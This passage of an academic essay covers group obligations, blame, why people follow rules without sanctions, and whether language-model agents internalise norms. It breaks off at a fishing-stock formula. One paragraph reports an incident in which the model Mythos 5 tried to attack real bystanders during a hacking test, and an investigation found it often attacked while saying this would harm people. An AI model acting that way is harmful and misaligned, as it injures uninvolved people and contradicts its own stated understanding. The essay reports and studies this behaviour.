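The reviewing norm needs only one copy per addressee, with names filled in. Each reviewer's copy determines whether she has complied and whom to blame if she hasn't. Individual copies also work for deciding whether each employee has done the task, but the managers who take the blame have no copy, because the norm isn't addressed to them. They would need a separate norm requiring them to make sure the employees do the work.

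For the tables, each child's copy can require a clean table and list "the class misses break" as the punishment, so everybody misses break if one table is dirty. These copies lead to the right verdicts, but they don't give the children all the goals they need. Once Amina has cleaned her table, her copy is fulfilled, and it doesn't give her the goal of getting Omar to clean his, although she will miss break if he doesn't.

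Copies can also handle a norm with a representative if a description picks out the representative. The rule about the flowerpot becomes "if *x* broke the flowerpot, *x* must confess". Every child has a copy, but only the culprit's becomes active. The same method works for "if *x* is the secretary, *x* must take the minutes" and "if *x* is the group leader, *x* must submit the report". The other students in the group have copies that never become active, but they still fail the course if the leader is late. The chairman needs a separate norm, as the managers do.

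The shop's limit of three children is harder to handle. A copy of the norm for each child could forbid being in the shop with three or more other children, and an observer could check each child separately. But if three children are in the shop and Omar walks in, all four copies are violated, and they don't determine who should leave. Aldewereld and colleagues give a similar example of a lift that may carry only eight people. No particular person is forbidden to be in the lift, so if there are too many people, the passengers have to agree on who gets out.

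The PhD students share one outcome, so if each student's copy of the norm required only that the supervisor's things be packed, every copy would get the same correct verdict. But the copies wouldn't specify what any student should pack, and the supervisor, who gets the blame, again has no copy. The classroom is the hardest case because the children must both act and answer for the result as a group.

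### An obligation with a deadline

Aldewereld and colleagues define a group obligation in temporal logic, which is a logic for statements about what will happen and when. Written on one line, the obligation is O(G, A, R, φ < δ). It means that a norm addressed to the group G obliges the actors A to bring about φ before the deadline δ, and that the group R is responsible. They define it as follows:

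∀[ ◇δ ∧ ( (¬δ ∧ ¬stit(A, φ) ∧ ¬viol) U ( (¬δ ∧ stit(A, φ) ∧ ○∀□¬viol) ∨ (δ ∧ viol) ) ) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- ∀ means "in every possible course of events".
- ◇δ means that the deadline arrives at some point.
- *p* U *q* means that *p* holds until *q* does.
- stit(A, φ) means that the actors see to it that φ is true.
- ○∀□¬viol means that from the next moment on, there is never a violation.
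- viol is short for viol(G, A, R, φ), a record that the norm has been violated, with the groups involved.

The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or".

In the classroom, G, A and R are each the whole class, φ is a clean room and δ is the start of break. The formula describes a waiting period in which break hasn't started and the children have neither cleaned the room nor violated the norm. The period can end when the children clean the room in time, after which they can never violate this obligation, or when break starts first, at which moment they violate it.

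The definition has consequences that a teacher might not expect. Children who finish exactly as the bell goes are too late. But if they finish at ten o'clock and tread mud across the floor at quarter past, they have still fulfilled the norm, because the room only has to become clean. Aldewereld and colleagues leave obligations to *keep* something in a certain state for future work. In the framework of López y López and colleagues, fulfilment depends only on the current state of the world, so the result would depend on when the teacher looked.

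Their formula for prohibitions is similar, except that δ marks when the prohibition ends, such as the shop's closing time, and may never occur. The actors violate the prohibition as soon as they bring about the forbidden outcome.

Violations are recorded against groups, so a dirty classroom counts as one violation by the class. If each of thirty children had their own copy of the norm requiring a clean room, the same dirty floor would count as thirty violations.

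### The classroom case by case

Suppose the class of thirty has divided the work, with one job for each child, and that Amina's job is to sweep the floor. The table compares the verdicts if each child has a norm naming the child and their own job, if each has a copy that requires only a clean room, and if there is one group norm of the kind that Aldewereld and colleagues define:

| What happens before break | A separate job for each child | A copy of "the room is clean" for each child | One group norm |
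|---|---|---|---|
| All the children do their jobs and the room is clean | 30 fulfilled | 30 fulfilled | Fulfilled |
| Amina plays football and nobody sweeps | 29 fulfilled, 1 violated | 30 violated | Violated |
| Amina plays football and Omar sweeps as well as doing his own job | 29 fulfilled, 1 violated | 30 fulfilled | Fulfilled |
| The caretaker cleans the room before the children start | 30 violated | 30 fulfilled | Violated |
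| All the children do their jobs, but nobody had the job of wiping up some spilt paint | 30 fulfilled | 30 violated | Violated |

When Omar does Amina's job, the class deserves its break, but Amina has still let the others down. We can see her failure only by considering each job separately.

Whether the norm is fulfilled when the caretaker cleans the room depends on what the rule is for. Copies of the norm that mention only the state of the room are fulfilled no matter who cleaned it. The group norm requires the children to see to it that the room is clean, which they haven't done. They could have delegated the cleaning, since Aldewereld and colleagues count delegation to an agent under one's power as seeing to something, but the caretaker acted without being asked. A teacher who only wants a clean room would let the class have its break, but one who wants the children to learn to work together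 might not, though it would be odd to make them clean a room that is already clean.

"Together" is also ambiguous. It could mean that every child has to take part, or only that the class has to produce the result. To help an agent decide how to act on a group norm, Aldewereld and colleagues give it a procedure that looks for the smallest sets of actors whose combined abilities are enough to fulfil the norm. If three children can do all the cleaning, the procedure can select those three and leave the other twenty-seven with nothing to do. This is efficient, but the teacher probably wanted every child to help.

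Agents who are responsible for a group norm can also agree to split it up. If the system's designers have stated that a room is clean when the floor is swept, the desks are wiped and the bins are empty, the children can replace the group norm with one norm for each result. Aldewereld and colleagues don't specify how agents should reach this agreement, and they note that converting group norms is computationally demanding in general. Splitting also relies on the designers' statement being complete. The three results don't cover the spilt paint, so somebody should still check the room.

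Aldewereld and colleagues also require the responsible group to have power over the actors. This is sensible for school attendance, because it would be unfair to punish parents who had no way of getting their children to school. It is less helpful in the classroom. In their formal model, one agent has power over another if any of the first agent's roles has power over any of the second's. Every role has power over itself, so the children, who all have the role of pupil, have power over one another. Amina can tell Omar to sweep, and he can tell her to do it instead. Aldewereld and colleagues warn designers about such loops and mention a stricter definition that rules out mutual power. Under that definition, however, no pupil has power over any pupil, and the class no longer meets the requirement. The class meets it only under the looser definition, which gives no child real authority over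 the rest, even though each child will lose their break if the others don't work.

### Who is to blame

Missing break falls on all thirty children alike. The teacher may still want to know whose fault it was. Royakkers, Grossi and Dignum, in *Organizational Structure and Responsibility* (2006), connect a group's obligation to its individual members through a plan. The plan divides the group's task into parts, says which parts must happen at the same time or in a certain order, and assigns each part to a role. They then define several kinds of responsibility:

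- An agent has *task-based responsibility* for a part of the task if the agent has the role to which the plan assigns it.
- An agent is *socially responsible* if it has task-based responsibility for a part, and achieving that part has become impossible or less likely.
- An agent is *causally responsible* if it does something that is bound to make the goal impossible or harder to achieve, when this wasn't already so.
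- An agent with task-based responsibility is *blameworthy* if it knows that it has the task and is able to do it.

Task-based responsibility exists before anything has gone wrong. Amina is responsible for the floor from the moment she becomes the sweeper. Blame comes only after something goes wrong, and even then she may not deserve it. Royakkers and colleagues give the example of a journal's editorial board whose chairman forgets to tell a member to review some papers within a week. The member doesn't review them, and the board misses its deadline. His inaction caused the delay, but it would be wrong to blame him, since he didn't know he was supposed to review the papers.

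They would look to the chairman instead. A member of an organisation is responsible for passing on a fact if they can check it, have a channel for passing it on, and know that another member can't do their job without it. So a child who forgets to put up the list of jobs may be more to blame for the dirty floor than Amina, who never saw the list.

Delegation can separate the agent who answers for a failure from the one who caused it. Suppose Amina is class captain, with authority over the others, and tells Omar to sweep for her. He now has an obligation to sweep. But Royakkers and colleagues hold that task-based responsibility can't be delegated, because it comes from the plan, and the plan still assigns the sweeping to Amina. If Omar goes out to play instead, he is causally responsible, but Amina has to answer to the class for the unswept floor. This seems right for organisations, because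 otherwise a manager could escape responsibility for a task by passing it to someone junior.

As printed, the formula for blameworthiness requires only that the agent has the task, knows this and is able to do it. It doesn't require that the agent failed to do the task, so Amina would be blameworthy even if she had swept the floor. Royakkers and colleagues make clear in their discussion that they mean failures, and adding the condition for social responsibility would correct the formula. They also write that an agent deserves blame if it *could* have known about its task, whereas the formula requires actual knowledge. The difference matters if the list of jobs was on the wall all week and Amina never looked at it. Castelfranchi would blame her, as he would blame a resident who throws his tax bill away unread.

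The definition of causal responsibility has a deeper problem, because it applies to one agent at a time. Suppose four children walk into the shop at once. If any one of them had come in alone, there would have been no violation, so no child did something that was bound to break the rule. None of them is causally responsible under the definition, although together they broke the rule. An account of what groups cause would need to cover combinations of actions.

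### Failures that are nobody's fault

If the class never divides the work, it has no plan, so nobody has task-based responsibility for anything. If the room is dirty at break, the class has violated its norm, but no child has neglected a job. Making a plan could be seen as a job in itself, and Royakkers and colleagues acknowledge that a group has to create its plan, assign its parts and decide what to do if the plan fails. But coordinating these activities requires another plan, which requires another, without end. They set this problem aside and consider only the coordination that a given plan needs.

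Tamminga and Hindriks offer a way to stop this regress, or at least to give the children something to do before they have a plan. They argue that a group can be obliged to bring about a result even when none of its members is individually obliged to do so. Each member instead has a "member obligation" to help ensure that the group fulfils its obligation. Amina is obliged to help get the classroom clean, but not to clean it all herself, which may be beyond her. At first, helping may mean helping to divide the work, much as on Gilbert's account. On this view, a child who sits reading while the others try to organise themselves is already failing to meet her member obligation, even though nobody has assigned her a job.

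A group fulfils its obligation only if its members' actions fit together, so good intentions aren't enough. In *Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions*, Tamminga and Duijf study groups that design and publicly adopt a plan, and work out when such a plan successfully coordinates the members' actions. Publicity matters for the same reason it did on the editorial board, since a child can't be expected to follow a plan she has never heard of.

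Even a good, public plan can fail without anyone being at fault. Suppose Amina is to sweep last, after the others have finished and gone to wash their hands, but she feels sick and runs to the nurse. She can't sweep, and the others, who have done their jobs, don't know that she has left, so the floor is still dirty when the bell rings. The class could have had a second sweeper ready, but if it prepared for every possible illness, it would spend more time planning than cleaning. It therefore seems more sensible to say that the group has failed but no member has.

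Blomberg and Petersson (2024) describe why it is troubling that a group can violate a moral obligation without each member having violated an individual one. A violation normally justifies blame, but a group has no feelings of its own to hurt, so its members feel the blame. On a view that goes back to John Stuart Mill, blame mainly serves to make people feel guilty, and guilt is unpleasant enough to count as a basic form of punishment. A member may therefore suffer for a violation she didn't commit.

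A child who did her job can regret that the room is dirty without feeling guilty, and a sensible teacher could tell the class that it had failed without accusing anyone. This makes the blame somewhat easier to bear, but not the lost break. People usually defend punishing a whole class by saying that it gives every child a reason to watch the others. The rule about clean tables needed children to have such a reason, and the separate copies didn't provide one. But this defence works only for children who had some chance of influencing the outcome, so it can't justify punishing those who were washing their hands.

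### Choosing a verdict

The treasurer needs a verdict on each resident to decide whom to fine, and Ben needs one on himself to know whether he still owes anything. Once someone has decided how to count exempt people, a council that judges individuals correctly can also add up these verdicts to work out whether 78% have paid. But if the council knows only that 78% have paid, it can't tell that Hal hasn't.

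The teacher could know that all thirty children had done their jobs and still not know whether the classroom was clean, because of the paint. She has to look at the room to decide about break. If she also wants to decide whether to have a word with Amina, she needs to know what Amina's job was, whether Amina knew about it and whether she was able to do it, none of which she can learn from the state of the room.

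The children also need both kinds of verdict, because the verdicts affect which goals they form. Suppose Amina has finished the floor with five minutes to go, and the child who should have emptied the bins is still looking for a bag. If Amina considers only her own job, she is done, but if she considers whether the class has done what the rule requires, she has a reason to find a bag.

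## Whether norm-following outlasts sanctions and expectations

Suppose a council abolishes the fine for not paying council tax. The next year it also stops recording who has paid, so neither officials nor neighbours can tell. The year after that, residents hear that most of the town has stopped paying. Some residents will stop paying at each stage, and theories of norms differ on which ones.

The pressured agent described by López y López and colleagues would stop paying first, followed by residents who wanted their neighbours' good opinion. Residents with Bicchieri's conditional preference could keep paying until too few others did, and those with Sripada and Stich's intrinsic motive might continue even longer.

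### A rule with no purpose

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) ran something close to this test with much smaller sums of money. Most of their 14,034 participants were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks.

Gächter and colleagues' framework, CRISP, treats conformity with a rule (C) as the result of four things: intrinsic respect for rules (R), extrinsic incentives such as fines (I), social expectations (S), and social preferences, meaning concern for how one's behaviour affects others (P). The social expectations are Bicchieri's two kinds, about what others do and what they approve of. Gächter and colleagues write C = f(R, I, S, P) but don't specify *f*, so CRISP lists the motives for conformity without explaining how they combine.

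In the main task, the participant moves a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. Each participant starts with 20 units of money worth $1 in total and loses one unit per second. The light turns green after 12 seconds. Participants read in the instructions that the fastest earn the most, and then that "the rule is to wait at the stop light until it turns green". According to the supplement to *Why people follow rules*, people who waited typically earned 35 cents, compared with 85 cents for those who didn't.

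Participants act alone and anonymously. Nobody punishes them for moving early, and moving early harms nobody. According to CRISP, if they wait, it can only be because they respect rules or because of what they think other people do and approve of.

Even so, 70% of them waited. Among participants who first answered questions about how much they would earn either way, 58% waited. In a version without a traffic light, where the rule was to wait in a grey area until a cross disappeared, 60% did. The rate was also 60% among students in a Nottingham laboratory, and other researchers have found rates between 50% and 65% in similar tasks.

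The one exception was in 2021, when Gächter and colleagues ran the experiment again on Mechanical Turk and only 25% of participants followed the rule. The supplement to *Why people follow rules* gives good reasons to distrust this result. About 60% of the participants used internet addresses that suggested they were hiding their location, and 40% said they had done a similar task before. Only 15% of the experienced participants followed the rule, compared with 32% of the others. But even 32% is well below the usual range. Perhaps people who do many such tasks learn that nothing happens to rule-breakers. If so, they take more than a few minutes to learn it, because people who did the original task alone three times in a row followed the rule about nine percentage points more often the third time than the first.

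### Taking the reasons away

In a further set of experiments, Gächter and colleagues added reasons for following the rule. For some participants, breaking it cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross. Others also risked losing everything they had earned in the task. The table lists the results in reverse, starting with the participants who had the most reasons to wait:

| What participants faced | Share who followed the rule |
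|---|---|
| A lost donation and a 90% risk of punishment for breaking the rule | 78% |
| A lost donation and a 10% risk of punishment | 62% |
| A lost donation only | 61% |
| Neither | 55% |
| Neither, and at most 20% of other people follow the rule | 36% |

The 10% risk made almost no difference, which makes sense financially, since someone who broke the rule could still expect about 77 cents (0.9 × 85), compared with 35 for waiting. With a 90% risk, the expected earnings from breaking it fell to about 9 cents, and compliance rose by 16 percentage points. But most of the people who waited under the 90% risk would apparently have waited without it, since 55% did so when they faced no penalty and had no donation to protect.

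The last row comes from different participants, who made choices about imagined situations. Gächter and colleagues first established that people have expectations about even this pointless rule by asking outsiders to guess what others would think and do. Nearly 80% guessed that most people would find waiting very socially appropriate, and the median guess was that 60% would wait. Other participants then chose whether to follow the rule in five scenarios, in which the share of people who follow it ranged from 0–20% to 81–100%. Compliance rose from 36% in the lowest scenario to 60% in the highest. When the scenarios instead varied how many people disapprove of rule-breaking, compliance rose from 40% to 60%.

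Gächter and colleagues estimate that about 30% of people are conditional followers, who follow the rule once enough others follow it or disapprove of breaking it. About 23% follow it in every scenario. Most of the rest never follow it, and some give irregular answers, such as following it only when hardly anyone else does.

Bicchieri's account predicts the conditional followers, but the 23% don't fit it unless they would count a fifth of the population as enough. Gächter and colleagues treat 23% as a lower bound on how many people respect the rule for its own sake, but the figure could be too high for two reasons.

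First, each participant considered only one kind of expectation. Suppose a woman follows a rule if either most people follow it or most people disapprove of breaking it. When she imagines that nobody follows it, she may assume that people still disapprove of breaking it, and when she imagines that nobody disapproves, she may assume that people still follow it. She would count as an unconditional follower in either version, but she would stop following the rule if she lost both expectations at once.

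Secondly, participants risked little money on some of their answers. They knew that their pay would depend only on their answer to the one scenario, out of five, that matched what people had really done. Anyone who expected about 60% to follow the rule could promise to follow it in the scenario where the fewest people did, with little risk that the promise would cost them money.

Another experiment avoids the problem that promises are easy to make. Participants did the task while watching up to six other circles, which replayed earlier participants' movements. Everyone was doing the task for the second time, and not all of them had answered the questions about pay. Of those who saw no other circles, 77% waited. In groups of two or more, a single rule-breaker lowered the rate by about eight percentage points. When all six broke the rule, 55% still waited, and among people who had answered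 the questions about pay, the rate never fell below 40%. Seeing everyone comply made no significant difference.

This resembles the dirty beach, where people see litter everywhere but still believe that others disapprove of it. Even after six circles had broken the rule, at least 87% of the people Gächter and colleagues asked still rated waiting as socially appropriate. If a conditional preference needs both expectations, many participants should have stopped waiting, and some did. Those who kept waiting may have had an intrinsic motive, but they had seen only six people and could reasonably have believed that most other participants waited.

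### Whether it matters who breaks the rule

If people follow norms because of what they expect from their own group, an outsider who breaks a rule should influence them less than an insider who does. *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 7,033 Americans. Participants moved a circle up a Y-shaped path. One branch paid $1 and the other 50 cents, and the rule was to take the 50-cent branch. The task involved no waiting, so patience couldn't affect the results.

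The researchers divided people by a seemingly trivial difference, whether they saw the dress in a well-known photograph as blue and black or as white and gold. In a pilot study, people gave more money to those who saw the same colours as they did. This bias was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans.

Each participant then watched seven others choose a branch. The rule was followed by 60.2% of participants when all seven others followed it and by 54.5% when one broke it. One violation lowered compliance by 8 points when all seven belonged to the participant's own group and by 5.6 points when all seven were outsiders. The 2.4-point difference is in the direction the researchers predicted but isn't statistically significant.

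The study's conclusion that rule-breaking spreads regardless of who does it is a little too strong. The experiment compares four groups of about 700 people each, so the margin of error is roughly seven percentage points either way. An insider's violation could therefore spread rule-breaking considerably more than an outsider's without the experiment detecting the difference.

Bicchieri and colleagues also suggest that the rule was too neutral for anyone to resent an outsider who broke it. Group membership may also matter more when people copy good examples than when they copy bad ones. In an earlier game about giving or taking money, Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022) found that people copied both good and bad examples from those they felt close to, but only bad examples from others.

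The violator's group may also have made so little difference because seeing a circle take the $1 branch makes people think about the dollar. In the traffic light task, questions about pay lowered compliance by about 12 points without giving participants any information about other people. If violations lower compliance partly by drawing attention to money, it shouldn't matter much who commits them, and their effect is weaker evidence of conditional preferences than it seems. The five scenarios are better evidence because participants saw the same payoffs in each.

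### Habit and obedience

People may wait at a red light on a screen because they have waited at thousands of real ones. This habit can't explain why 60% also waited for a cross to disappear, or why most people took the worse-paid branch of the Y, but a broader habit of following instructions could. Questions about pay, which made people work out how much they would lose by following the rule, reduced compliance from 70% to 58%. This suggests that some people had followed the rule without thinking, but the 58% followed it knowing this amount.

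Obedience to the experimenter is harder to rule out. The experimenter stated the rule, and participants may have waited to please him or her, like Milgram's volunteers. Gächter and colleagues reply that this isn't a flaw, because rules are demands for a certain behaviour, and they wanted to find out how people respond to such demands. This is a fair answer for rules that an authority issues, such as the requirement to pay council tax. Castelfranchi would even consider it ideal to obey because the right person gave the order. The answer is less convincing for customs like queueing, which nobody issues. An experimenter could separate obedience to the experimenter from respect for the rule by letting earlier participants make the rule and telling later ones that they had.

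Nobody could have internalised this rule in the few minutes the task takes. If people followed it for its own sake, they must have arrived with a more general motive, such as a goal of respecting norms, which Castelfranchi thinks children acquire from their upbringing. Sripada and Stich's theory is mainly about specific norms that people pick up from their community, like taking one's shoes off at the door. The experiments don't test whether the motive to follow such norms outlasts sanctions and expectations.

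The rule-followers may also have been avoiding shame, a penalty they would have imposed on themselves. Gächter and colleagues found that people prone to shame were more likely to follow the rule, whereas the main personality traits made little difference. If people followed it to avoid shame, they had only introjected the rule, in Deci and Ryan's sense. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people follow rules without external sanctions, but weaker evidence that they do so for the sake of the rule.

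### After punishment stops

None of these participants followed the rule under threat and then saw the threat disappear, as the residents did when the council abolished its fine. *Punish and Voice* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2013) studied this situation with 144 students at the University of Valencia. The students played in fixed groups of four for thirty rounds. In each round, every student received 20 units of money and decided how many to contribute to a fund that benefited the whole group. A student earned more by leaving the contributions to others.

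In the first ten rounds students could only contribute. In the next ten, some groups could also punish. A student could pay one unit to take three from someone else. Other groups could send messages instead, saying how much one should contribute and choosing one of three reasons: that everyone would be better off, that it is what one should do, or that there would be consequences otherwise. A third set of groups could do both. In the last ten rounds, nobody could punish or send messages. The average contributions were:

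| Rounds | Punishment only | Messages only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 6.25 | 8.33 | 8.23 |
| 16–20 | 10.65 | 9.90 | 14.46 |
| 21–30 | 3.75 | 5.05 | 9.08 |

Punishment alone raised contributions while it lasted, but contributions then fell below their original level. Groups that could both punish and send messages contributed more, and punished only about a sixth as often as groups that could only punish. In the last ten rounds, the groups that had been able to do both still contributed more than twice as much as the others.

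The experiment does not show that punishment alone reduced the students' willingness to contribute. Contributions were already falling during the first ten rounds, as they usually do in such games. No group played all thirty rounds without punishment or messages, so the students who had only punished might have ended up at 3.75 even without punishment.

Andrighetto and colleagues attribute the results to the norm's salience, or prominence. Students learn from messages what the norm requires, and from punishment that people take it seriously. Someone who loses three units without explanation has to guess what they did wrong. A finding by Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, fits this explanation. When they paid outsiders to punish, the people who were punished contributed less to others. Alam and Rai argue that payment makes punishment a weaker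 signal about norms, presumably because the punisher may only want the money.

The Valencia experiment doesn't show that the students had internalised a norm. They stayed in the same groups and continued to see one another's contributions. A student whose partners had been giving 14 units could reasonably expect them to continue, and that expectation is enough for someone with a conditional preference to keep giving too. Contributions also fell by more than a third once punishment and messages ended.

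### An agent that stops calculating

Three years earlier, Andrighetto and colleagues had built EMIL-I-A, the version of EMIL-A whose norm-following is meant to outlast sanctions. At first, it compares the benefits of breaking a norm with the risk of punishment each time the norm applies. It internalises the norm when it meets two conditions:

- The norm's salience is above a certain threshold.
- The agent has made the calculation more than a certain number of times, and reached the same decision every time.

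The second condition represents saving effort. Suppose a driver works out at every red light whether the time she would gain is worth the risk of a fine, and always decides to stop. After a while she might as well stop calculating. Andrighetto and colleagues think other things also help people internalise norms, such as how well a norm fits those they already have, and whether it tells them what to do when they have no time to think. But EMIL-I-A uses only salience and repeated calculation.

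After the agent has internalised the norm, it complies automatically but continues to update the norm's salience, as EMIL-A does. Both its own and other agents' compliance and violations affect salience. If salience falls far enough, the agent goes back to calculating whether to comply, and may decide to break the norm.

An agent works out the change in a norm's salience from a weighted total. Under the weights the designers chose, each agent that complies adds 0.33 to this total, and each violator who escapes punishment subtracts 0.66. If the agent sees no punishments or messages, and we ignore its own behaviour, salience starts to fall once more than a third of the others break the norm. The agent's compliance can therefore outlast punishment, but not for long if many others then stop complying. In this respect, the agent is more like someone with Bicchieri's conditional preference who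 reacts slowly than like the girl who takes her shoes off when she is alone.

It is also doubtful whether EMIL-I-A follows norms for their own sake. In Andrighetto and colleagues' theory, internalising a norm means following it for its own sake, but the agent they built merely stops comparing costs and benefits and complies automatically. This looks more like a habit that a warning signal can interrupt.

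### The simulations

Andrighetto and colleagues tested the agent in simulated populations of 100. At each step, random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent can cooperate or defect. Agents can then punish defectors, which lowers the punisher's payoff by one unit and the defector's by four. Ten of the agents are educators, who hold a norm of cooperating from the start and tell others about it. The rest are either internalisers, which use EMIL-I-A, or strategic agents, which don't represent norms and repeat whichever action has given them the highest payoff. Until an internaliser has internalised the norm, it defects whenever it estimates the risk of punishment at 30% or less.

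The chance that a punishment could be carried out stayed constant in some runs and gradually rose or fell in others. In the runs most relevant here, punishment was possible until step 600 and then stopped completely. By then, the internalisers had generally internalised the norm.

Cooperation remained stable after punishment stopped if the population contained many internalisers. With few internalisers, the strategic agents soon discovered that they could defect safely, and their unpunished defections lowered the norm's salience until the internalisers went back to calculating whether to cooperate. Agents that could follow norms but not internalise them defected as soon as the risk they perceived fell below 30%. Populations with more internalisers also needed fewer punishments while punishment was possible.

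A population made up entirely of internalisers would keep following a norm that had become pointless. Because everyone would comply automatically, nobody would break the norm, so its salience would never fall and nobody would reconsider it. Andrighetto and colleagues conclude that such a society needs some members who still calculate whether to comply.

In 2015, EMIL-I-A's designers moved it to a simulated market in which 50 agents ask one another for computing services. Sharing a service keeps an agent busy for a while, so a selfish agent prefers to use other agents' services without offering its own. The market has two possible norms, always sharing and sharing only if the service will be of high quality. An agent internalises a norm when the norm's salience reaches the maximum and the agent has made the same decision ten times in a row. It drops the norm when the norm's salience has fallen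 to zero and the other norm is more salient.

The designers repeatedly changed how many customers a service could handle and what quality the customers wanted, and the EMIL-I-A agents switched between the norms in response. When the designers mixed them with agents that only maximised their own payoffs, the share of successful transactions rose in proportion to the number of EMIL-I-A agents. But this is weak evidence about internalisation, because the selfish agents also knew nothing about norms, never punished anyone and chose a quarter of their actions at random. Any of these differences could explain why they did worse. A better comparison would be with EMIL-I-A agents that could not internalise norms.

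### What the simulations can establish

The simulations do show that cooperation can continue after punishment stops if agents track salience in this way, stop calculating after enough repetitions and make up a large enough part of the population. This result is informative because the number of internalisers needed isn't obvious from the design. Other results are less informative. Agents that can't internalise norms defect when the risk falls below 30% because their designers programmed them to.

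*Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (2021) uses simulations to study whether agents that internalise norms can spread when they start out rare. The researchers built two models because, they point out, minor changes to the program can greatly change the results of such simulations.

A simulation that produces results like people's can't show that people work in the same way. Andrighetto and colleagues also simulated their Valencia experiment, using agents that weigh self-interest against the salience of a norm. As with the students, cooperation was highest and lasted longest when agents could both punish and send messages. The researchers take this as support for their explanation, but other models could probably produce the same ranking of three conditions. The simulation also differed from the experiment in one respect: after punishment and messages ended, cooperation fell faster among the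 agents than among the students. The researchers suggest that the students may have tried to resist the decline, which the agents couldn't do.

An agent without any norms could also keep cooperating after punishment stops. Suppose a strategic agent has learned that defecting gets it punished. If it rarely experiments, it will keep cooperating for a long time because it is slow to discover that defecting has become safe. From the outside, it would look just like an agent that had internalised the norm.

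To find out whether people resemble EMIL-I-A, researchers would have to look at how people decide as well as what they do. For example, an experiment could let players check the current risk of punishment for free before each decision. If the model is right, players who have cooperated many times in a row should stop checking, and should start checking again after seeing several others defect and go unpunished.

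## Whether language-model agents internalise norms

EMIL-I-A's designers could tell when their agent had internalised a norm because they had programmed the conditions for internalising it. Nobody programs such conditions into a language model. It learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it, and what it learns is stored across billions of numbers, called weights, which nobody can read like a list of rules.

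van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe a language-model agent as a model plus a "harness". The harness is ordinary code that puts together the text the model reads, calls the model and runs the tools it asks for. Suppose a household uses such an agent to pay its bills. The norm of paying council tax could be in the agent's instructions, in notes the agent has written for itself, or in dispositions it acquired in training.

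### Instructions, memory and training

If the householder adds "pay the council tax every November" to the instructions, the model reads this line each time the harness calls it. It can then plan for the tax and weigh it against a request to save money. But *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model uses a fact from its prompt only for the current session, and its underlying knowledge does not change. The instruction therefore lets the agent represent the norm, which is the weakest sense of internalisation, but only while the line is in the prompt. Nothing shows that the agent has accepted the norm. It has received a demand from outside, much like the obligations that an organisation sends to an N-2APL agent.

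Many harnesses also let an agent save notes and read them in later sessions. Suppose the agent reads a letter from the council, decides that the household must pay, and saves a note saying so. This could count as adoption, because the agent chose to keep the norm as something to reason with. But when the harness later puts the note back into the prompt, the model reads it in the same way as an instruction from someone else, and the agent may not be able to tell that it wrote the note itself.

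Training changes the weights, so a trained model may pay the tax even if its prompt doesn't mention a norm. The weights are the only one of the three places where a norm could remain after every instruction and note is deleted, so they are the natural place to look for a norm that an agent follows for its own sake. But training also teaches a model about many norms that it may have no disposition to follow, just as the traveller can know that diners leave a tip without being disposed to leave one.

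A language model can say that an action would harm people and still take it. In a July 2026 security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the hacking test it was taking. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then put the model through simulated versions of the incident. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

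### An agent that writes down its norms

*Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (Ren, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes an early design that relies on memory, called CRSEC after its modules for creating and representing norms, spreading them, evaluating them and complying with them. Ten agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 spent two simulated days around a café. Three were "norm entrepreneurs", who began with norms and wanted others to adopt them. The other seven began with none. Some of these seven liked to smoke in public or talk loudly, and others objected to such behaviour.

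Each agent has a personal database of norms. Each entry contains the norm in plain English, an importance score from 1 to 100, and a label for whether the norm describes what people usually do or prescribes what they ought to do. Two further marks show whether the entry is active and whether it is valid.

Norms spread from one agent to another through conversation. An agent that sees someone break one of its norms may start a conversation about it. Entrepreneurs always do, while ordinary agents decide according to their personality. The listener stores any norm it finds in the conversation in its database, marked inactive and invalid. The model then checks that the entry matches the conversation, has the right label, and neither duplicates nor conflicts with a norm the agent already has. If the entry passes, it becomes active and valid. The harness then includes it in the prompt whenever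 the agent plans its day or chooses an action, though the agent can still decide not to comply.

The active entry corresponds to the private copy in the framework of López y López and colleagues. The inactive entry is closer to just a record that somebody has mentioned a norm. But the conditions for adoption are quite different. Ren and colleagues' agents check for duplicates, as López y López and colleagues require, but they don't check whether the norm comes from a recognised authority or whether they have any reason to accept it. Their check mainly catches mistakes by the language model.

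The copies can also drift from the original norm. When the importance scores in a database total more than a set limit, the agent sorts its norms into groups and replaces each group with a more general norm. "No smoking indoors" might be replaced by something like "keep shared spaces pleasant". López y López and colleagues wouldn't count the broader norm as an instance of the original, although people seem to remember rules in a fairly similar way.

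One of the agents, Carlos, is a seasoned smoker. At 9.00 another customer tells him that his smoke is harmful, and he apologises and puts out his cigarette. Twelve minutes later he is smoking in the café again. This time an entrepreneur tells him that smoking inside is strictly prohibited, and at 9.17 the norm passes the check and enters his database. The next day he takes it into account in his plans, and when another agent lights up, he reminds them of it. The check compares new norms only with existing ones. Carlos's liking for cigarettes is in his description, not among his norms, so it can't stop him from adopting the new norm.

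Ren and colleagues ran the experiment five times. By the end of the second day of every run, all ten agents had adopted and were following the norms against smoking indoors and being noisy. Tipping after meals also became a norm each time, though more slowly. The agents were evenly split on tipping at the start, but two of the five supporters were entrepreneurs.

It isn't clear how much of this is due to the databases. The harness shows every agent its active norms before it acts, and the models' training data surely included many statements that people shouldn't smoke in cafés. An experimenter could test the databases' role by deleting the entry from Carlos's database overnight, along with any record of the two conversations. If he smoked in the café the next morning, he had adopted the norm only as an entry in his database.

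### Villagers at a shared lake

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, let agents make their own norms about a resource they shared. The agents are villagers who fish from one lake. In each round, a villager chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and catches fish in proportion to this effort and to the number of fish in the lake. The villager must eat a fixed amount and starves if its balance falls below zero. After the catch, the fish multiply:

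next stock = S + r · S · (1 − S/K)

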